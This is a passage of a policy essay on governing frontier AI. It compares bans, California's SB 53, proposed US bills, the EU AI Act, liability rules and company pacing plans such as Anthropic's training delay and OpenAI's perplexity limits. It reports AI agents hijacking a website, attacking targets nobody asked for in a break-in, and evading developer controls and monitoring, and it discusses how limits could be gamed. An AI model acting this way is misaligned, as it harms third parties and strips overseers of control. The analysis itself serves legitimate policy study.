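Better methods are even harder to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After about seven years at the slowest rate, or less than two at the fastest, a run that now needs 30,000 chips for 100 days would fit within the draft agreement's unmonitored limit of 16 chips. At the slowest rate, the same run would need only a single data center chip after a little over nine years, close to the ten years that Yudkowsky and Soares mention.

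Restrictions on research could slow this down, and Barnett thinks some would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can now advance the most capable AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might be noticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

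A ban would be hardest to enforce if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before it took effect. A finished model can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites than those used for training. Even if the owner deleted the model, they might still be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

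Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a more dangerous one. His plan would let people keep using existing models because he thinks none has reached that level. That may already be too optimistic, given METR's estimate for Anthropic and what Anthropic and OpenAI employees have said about their companies' unreleased models. If one of those models meets Barnett's definition, a ban that monitored only large training runs would come too late to contain it.

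He considers some of the obstacles reversible. A government that refuses international inspections can later accept them, and companies can lose their political influence. But knowledge of better methods and copies of dangerous models are almost impossible to take back. Since nobody can predict when restraint will stop being feasible, he recommends that governments act early, with measures that impose relatively little burden now.

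Early action gives governments power over computing before they have agreed that anything needs to be banned, and they might keep that power even if the danger turned out to be small. But waiting could also make governments more powerful. A government that starts by tracking large data centers can leave small ones alone. If it starts only after dangerous models can run on a few chips, it will have to search universities, offices and perhaps private homes.

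## What regulation would require instead of a ban

Most opponents of a ban want some rules. They would let companies keep building frontier models, but make them publish their safety plans, pass tests, or pay for the harm their models cause. How strict the rules are depends on what a developer must do, who checks, what happens if the developer fails to comply, and whether anyone can stop a model.

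The American government has already stopped AI models without an AI law. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). In his June order, President Trump only asked companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system, although the White House had not published the framework behind it and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills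 yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

If Congress passes nothing, the United States will probably end up with an improvised kind of licensing that few people outside the government can read or challenge.

### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report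 dangers.

The law doesn't let anyone stop a model, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour.

The law's supporters chose this mild approach deliberately. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may get stuck with useless rules, while one that waits leaves people exposed. Disclosure gives officials evidence for writing better laws later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's support of such laws in 2025. He thought that while the dangers were still vague, a stricter law could easily have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

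In September 2026, during SB 53's first year, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept quiet. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hijacked website may well meet neither condition, in which case OpenAI could have kept the incident secret without breaking the law. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

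The law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, but the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Other states have copied the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference from the other two. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on published safety frameworks is emerging in the United States and abroad.

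Many campaigners don't think this goes far enough. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others told Senate leaders in a September letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. California seems to agree. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

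### An aviation agency for AI

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block models. Amodei compared them to cars, drugs and especially airplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft and can ground them later if they prove dangerous. Amodei wants the government to have an equivalent power to block or reverse the release of frontier models.

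Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its framework, would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and regular risk reports, protect their weights and training systems, and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they would be significant even for a rich company.

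Aviation also shows how such a system can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and regulators grounded the plane only after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 had killed 346 people. American airlines could not fly it for 20 months. Regulators can order a closed AI model withdrawn in much the same way, but they can't recall the weights of an open one, and a first accident with a very capable model might be far worse than the two crashes.

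The bill that Anthropic then took to Congress was weaker than its June proposal. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Under the draft, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to convince a court that the risk met this standard.

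Automated AI research is no longer a ground for blocking a model, although Anthropic's June text named it as a danger. "Imminent" is also much harder to prove than the "significant risk" of the earlier text. Suppose evaluators find that a model would make it far easier for a skilled biologist to build a weapon, but know of nobody who plans to try. Most people would call that a significant risk, but a company's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent.

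The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* points out that it would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop one. Officials now improvise with export law, and the bill might replace that loosely defined power with a narrow one. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. A narrow power has some merit, since a president could use a loosely defined one to punish a company that had annoyed him. The framework asks for protection against that, but a rule against political favouritism could provide it without the word "imminent".

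### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stricter proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. That bill still blocked new state laws on the subjects it covered. Trahan's November revision lets states go further and adds a category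 of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government would license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers had frameworks that could adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that a separate auditor would certify that a company was following its own framework. These checks improve on SB 53, under which a company can faithfully follow a poor plan. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model, even one used only by the company's own staff.

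Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require all companies to accept independent monitors instead of relying on companies to volunteer.

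The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before anyone, including the company's staff, used them, and the models would have to meet government standards. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how quickly a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues observe that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

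| Proposal | What a developer must do | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Test for four dangers, publish the results, protect its systems | At least one independent evaluator | The government, if the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Anthropic's bill, October | Undergo periodic evaluation | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, if the risk is imminent and very large |
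| FRONTIER Act, revised | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet government standards before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or issuing an emergency order |

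In the earlier hypothetical, a company's half-trained model turns out on day 60 to do most of an AI researcher's work. A rule about release gives the company no reason to stop. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test the model before staff could use it, and CAISI could already have limited how far the company's models might advance. Such a rule comes close to a conditional ban. The main difference is that a regulator could apply it to one company or one dangerous step while everyone else carried on.

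### Evaluators whom companies pay

Independent evaluation is only useful if evaluators are willing to report bad results. Anthropic's bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who fails a model would still be paid, but the company might not hire them again.

Economists have measured how much this matters in a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements.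 These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

This is among the best evidence that regulation can change conduct and not just paperwork. A federal agency could easily apply its lesson by collecting fees from AI companies, assigning the evaluators itself and repeating some of their tests. But pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, while evaluators of AI models often have to decide what to measure, so even honest ones can reach the wrong answer.

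Licensed evaluators also need to face consequences for careless work. IAPP reports that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have shielded verification organisations from liability. Firms might refuse the work without some protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but a complete shield would mean they risked little by approving a dangerous model. The threat of losing their licence could replace some of the pressure of liability, provided the regulator notices their mistakes.

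The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions why the government should build a private market, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and a government team might work faster and more independently. The paper discusses another proposed federal framework, but the point applies equally to FRONTIER and MONITOR. It also warns that a rule of this kind is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The SAFE draft would need even more government staff because its evaluators work inside the companies.

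### The European mixture

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others. Since February 2025 it has banned practices including social scoring, which means ranking people by their behaviour and treating them badly as a result. Companies can't build facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

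These bans cover uses of AI, so a company can lawfully sell a model that could score citizens. They were also fairly easy to accept because few large companies depended on the banned practices. For both reasons, they are poor evidence for how a ban on frontier training would work, but they show that a legislature can prohibit some things and regulate others in the same law.

General-purpose models come under different rules. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027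 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation.

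The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, which is the stage that supporters of a ban consider most dangerous. A company can therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that only its own staff use, or an accident during a test. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building it elsewhere.

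The EU has also struggled to keep to its timetable. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. The bans, which need far fewer technical standards, started on time.

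### Making developers pay for harm

Liability means that whoever causes harm has to compensate the victims. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company was careless, while under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. Under either rule, a company can build a model without anyone's permission, and courts decide whether it owes compensation after harm has occurred.

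Liability could make a company more careful, but less so if the company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of harm on average, so a company that would have to pay for the whole disaster should buy it. If the company is worth only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, and lawyers would call it judgment-proof. The precaution then saves the company just $20 million on average, so it isn't worth buying.

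Liability is best suited to frequent and moderate harms, which bans on superintelligence hardly address. The largest AI companies can pay large damages. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when its shares started trading in November 2026, so a $10 billion bill would hurt the company without ruining it. Startups could carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to inspect their work. But no company or insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction, and after a large pandemic there might not be enough money or working courts to compensate victims.

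Several proposals would extend liability for harm caused by AI. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. If it had been law in July, Hugging Face could probably have recovered its losses from OpenAI more easily. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies in a September draft that would also have overridden state laws. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

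Proving the cause may be the hardest part of a liability case. If a criminal uses three different models to plan an attack, a court has to decide which one made the difference, perhaps from records that only the developers hold. Disclosure rules would help. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework it reviewed covered liability in a single sentence of principle, although liability was supposed to create consequences for breaching the other duties.

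### Protecting society instead of restricting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose any policy that limits who may build or obtain powerful AI, including licensing as well as bans. They call such policies "nonproliferation". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools safely.

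They think such limits will become harder to enforce as more people learn to build capable models. Limits would also concentrate power in the few companies that remained and make everyone depend on the same few models, so one flaw could do damage everywhere. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

They use phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving up passwords, to show where they would put defences. A model asked to write a friendly message from a bank can't tell whether the person asking works for the bank, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its link leads. Training models to refuse such requests would annoy honest users, while better filters would catch phishing emails whether people or machines wrote them.

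Parts of this approach have wide support. Anthropic's June framework recommends screening synthetic DNA orders, monitoring for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. These measures would be useful even if AI progress stopped, but AI companies usually don't pay for them. A hospital that replaces its software to keep out AI-assisted hackers, for example, pays a cost that an AI developer helped create.

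Resilience helps less against systems that escape control. Anthropic admits that its ideas for this are less developed than those for biology and hacking. The July break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents used exposed passwords that better security would have removed. But the agents also used previously unknown software flaws, which nobody can fix before finding them. Defenders could use equally capable models to find the flaws first, but they would need early access to those models, which is another argument against keeping the best ones inside a few companies.

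Their expectation of slow change is weakest for AI companies. A bank may take years to trust a new model with its accounts, while the company that built the model can use it for AI research the same day. METR's finding that such use is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that AI research, the most dangerous use, may also be the fastest to spread.

### What became of the promises to stop

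Company safety frameworks once seemed to offer a compromise between regulation and a pause. In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, defended this approach that October in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. A scaling policy, he argued, states that condition in advance and is far easier for a company to accept than an immediate halt. Governments could later turn the best policies into law.

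Critics answered that the companies' conditions were vague and that the companies would judge for themselves whether they had met them. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, also from October 2023, objected that the policies didn't say how much risk was acceptable, whereas safety rules in other industries do. Hubinger's defence was reasonable as long as companies kept their promise when it became expensive, or governments began enforcing it before then.

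Governments were slow to act, and companies weakened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop on its own, reasoning that a pause by one careful company would achieve little if less careful ones carried on. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

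Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but it also seems to support the 2023 critics. If a company expects rivals to keep going, its promise to stop is least reliable when it matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts voluntary commitments as a temporary measure but warns against a decade of them with "no enforceable accountability". A legal duty on all frontier developers would stop companies from using domestic rivals as an excuse, but they could still point to China.

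### Better conduct or more paperwork

Like a ban, the alternatives make development responsible only if they change how people work. The July break-in is a useful test of them because much is known about what went wrong, including that OpenAI had left monitoring software switched off.

SB 53 was in force throughout and did not prevent the incident. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act might have asked whether the monitoring software was running, but only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to use it. A government evaluator working inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing. Liability would have given OpenAI a financial reason to be careful, though probably not a strong one, since the damage was limited. The AI Act's exemption for testing might have kept the Commission from intervening.

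The rules that seem most likely to change conduct give outsiders close access to the work and the power to interrupt it. They are also the most intrusive and the hardest to staff. Published frameworks and reports are less burdensome, and they improve one kind of responsibility because employees and journalists can compare what a company does with what it wrote.

Disclosure and testing do little for inclusion, the part of responsible innovation that gives affected people a say. If Congress adopted the SAFE draft, a company could satisfy every evaluator and still put a profession out of work without consulting anyone in it. A ban decided by a few officials would have the same problem, but the Statement on Superintelligence does require public support before its proposed ban is lifted.

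People who write AI rules also move easily between government and industry. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen authors. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. They may be the best people for those jobs, but a regulator with few other places to recruit from still needs rules about who may inspect a former or future employer.

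### Why supporters of a ban are not satisfied

Supporters of a ban object that danger can arise during training, long before anyone asks permission to release a model. Someone could steal the weights, staff could start using the model to build its successor, or the model could escape during a test. A legal duty to test hacking ability would require more experiments like the one that went wrong in July, so the tests need strict rules about isolation and monitoring.

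This objection is very strong against MONITOR-style approval if approval is required only before release. It is weaker against the SAFE draft, which covers internal use and the pace of development, or the July version of FRONTIER, whose emergency orders could apply to internal models. Even those rules depend on an official recognising the danger in time. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown even if no one has decided what evidence would justify one or practised carrying it out.

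They also say that nobody knows how to test for the worst risks, and many supporters of regulation agree. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends licensed private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet", in the hope that paying customers will lead to better ones. That could work, just as demand for safer buildings helped to create fire testing. In the meantime, the regulator has to decide what to do with a model it can't assess. Anthropic's October bill would let the model go ahead because it puts the burden of proof on the state, while Aguirre's wording would not.

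Regulators could get more reliable evidence by looking at more than test results. They could require a company to keep its best models off the internet, limit what agents may do without a person's approval, and show that its monitoring works by having experts try to defeat it. These measures don't depend on knowing a model's exact goals or abilities. They would probably be enough to prevent many accidents, but supporters of a ban don't expect them to contain a system far more capable than the people guarding it.

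The complaint about timing is that most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028, about ten months after the end of the year in which Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. Congress may also be slow to pass it. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

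Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to give up on legislation. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE draft would start almost at once, and Congress could shorten the 18 months. State laws are already in force. A ban would also have to get through Congress, where it has fewer supporters, and the September bill needs a new federal department before its pause can end. Slow legislation is therefore more a reason to act sooner than to prefer a ban. A ban does have one advantage in an emergency, since officials can order everyone to stop before they have agreed how to test anything.

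Some people who want a halt treat testing laws as a step towards it. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomes an earlier Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, with nationalisation among the options. The institute's own draft treaty is much stricter, but a government that has never inspected a frontier laboratory would struggle to enforce a treaty against one. The inspectors it trained for a testing law could also enforce a treaty.

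## Slowdowns proposed by the companies themselves

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed an option between a ban and ordinary regulation, in which companies agree to build frontier models more slowly. Companies could start immediately, without waiting for Congress or a treaty. However, the plan relies on firms that are competing to build the best model to keep an agreement that nobody can yet enforce.

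### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

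By "pacing" Amodei does not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but take long enough to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
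- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

He also answers Patel's question, "Pause to do what?" He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. The same reasoning could justify delaying a pause until models are even more useful to study, but his fear of what a swarm could do within a year is a reason not to wait.

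### What the evaluators can see and say

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately because it didn't need other companies to agree. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would also track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some evaluators had started work by the end of November.

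An evaluator with full access to a company may still be unable to publish much of what it learns. METR had unusually close access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

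Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is fair, because publishing a better training method would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Why six weeks shrink to days

On 30 November, in the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

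Anthropic will also try out a waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei would like a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research.

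In an invented example, Anthropic's next model would make its researchers 6% faster, but they get it six weeks late. They still do 42 days of research at their present speed, so they lose only 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If the model would make them 50% faster, they lose 21 days' work, which they can make up in 14 days once they have the model. They would lose the full six weeks only if they also stopped the research. Any better methods they find in the meantime can go into the delayed model, which may then be stronger than the one they would have started in November.

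However, the estimate doesn't measure what Amodei said the delay was for. Six more weeks of security work could be valuable even if the pause barely delays dangerous capabilities, especially if Christiano is right that stolen weights would force American companies to keep racing. Capabilities research may also have slowed somewhat. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

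The 14-day wait sounds like less of a sacrifice but could matter more, because it would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group expects it would delay two milestones: AI that can do all of that research, by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

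Those last figures are generous because they are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Companies that agree to slow down have to define how fast is too fast. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 22 November 2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

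During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, by giving every possible token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Suppose a model gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely tokens. If the model gave each token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2, and a perfect predictor's would be 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

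OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.7.

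Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in most bills and treaties, because it falls whether a company uses more chips or finds better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. But Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would have to agree on a number without knowing what a model just beyond it could do.

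*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their proposal is close to the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, except that the companies would agree on the limits among themselves.

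### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pre-training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

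Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better at predicting text, the task models are trained on in pre-training. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve much on GPT-4's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, they could have kept to the agreement and still made most of the progress of those years. The limit would be more restrictive today, since OpenAI's pre-training has been improving quickly again.

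Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by adjusting their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which someone could surely build but which would score terribly on ordinary text.

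Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their models' perplexities, because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. A model that treats the word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. Evaluators could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would also need a common set of test texts that no company had trained on.

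Kaplan still worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers never intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time to find better ways of training, which would create an overhang.

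Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game but harder to agree on. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training, and he never proposed using it alone. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would help, though less than other ways of slowing down.

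### Too strict for Zuckerberg, too weak for others

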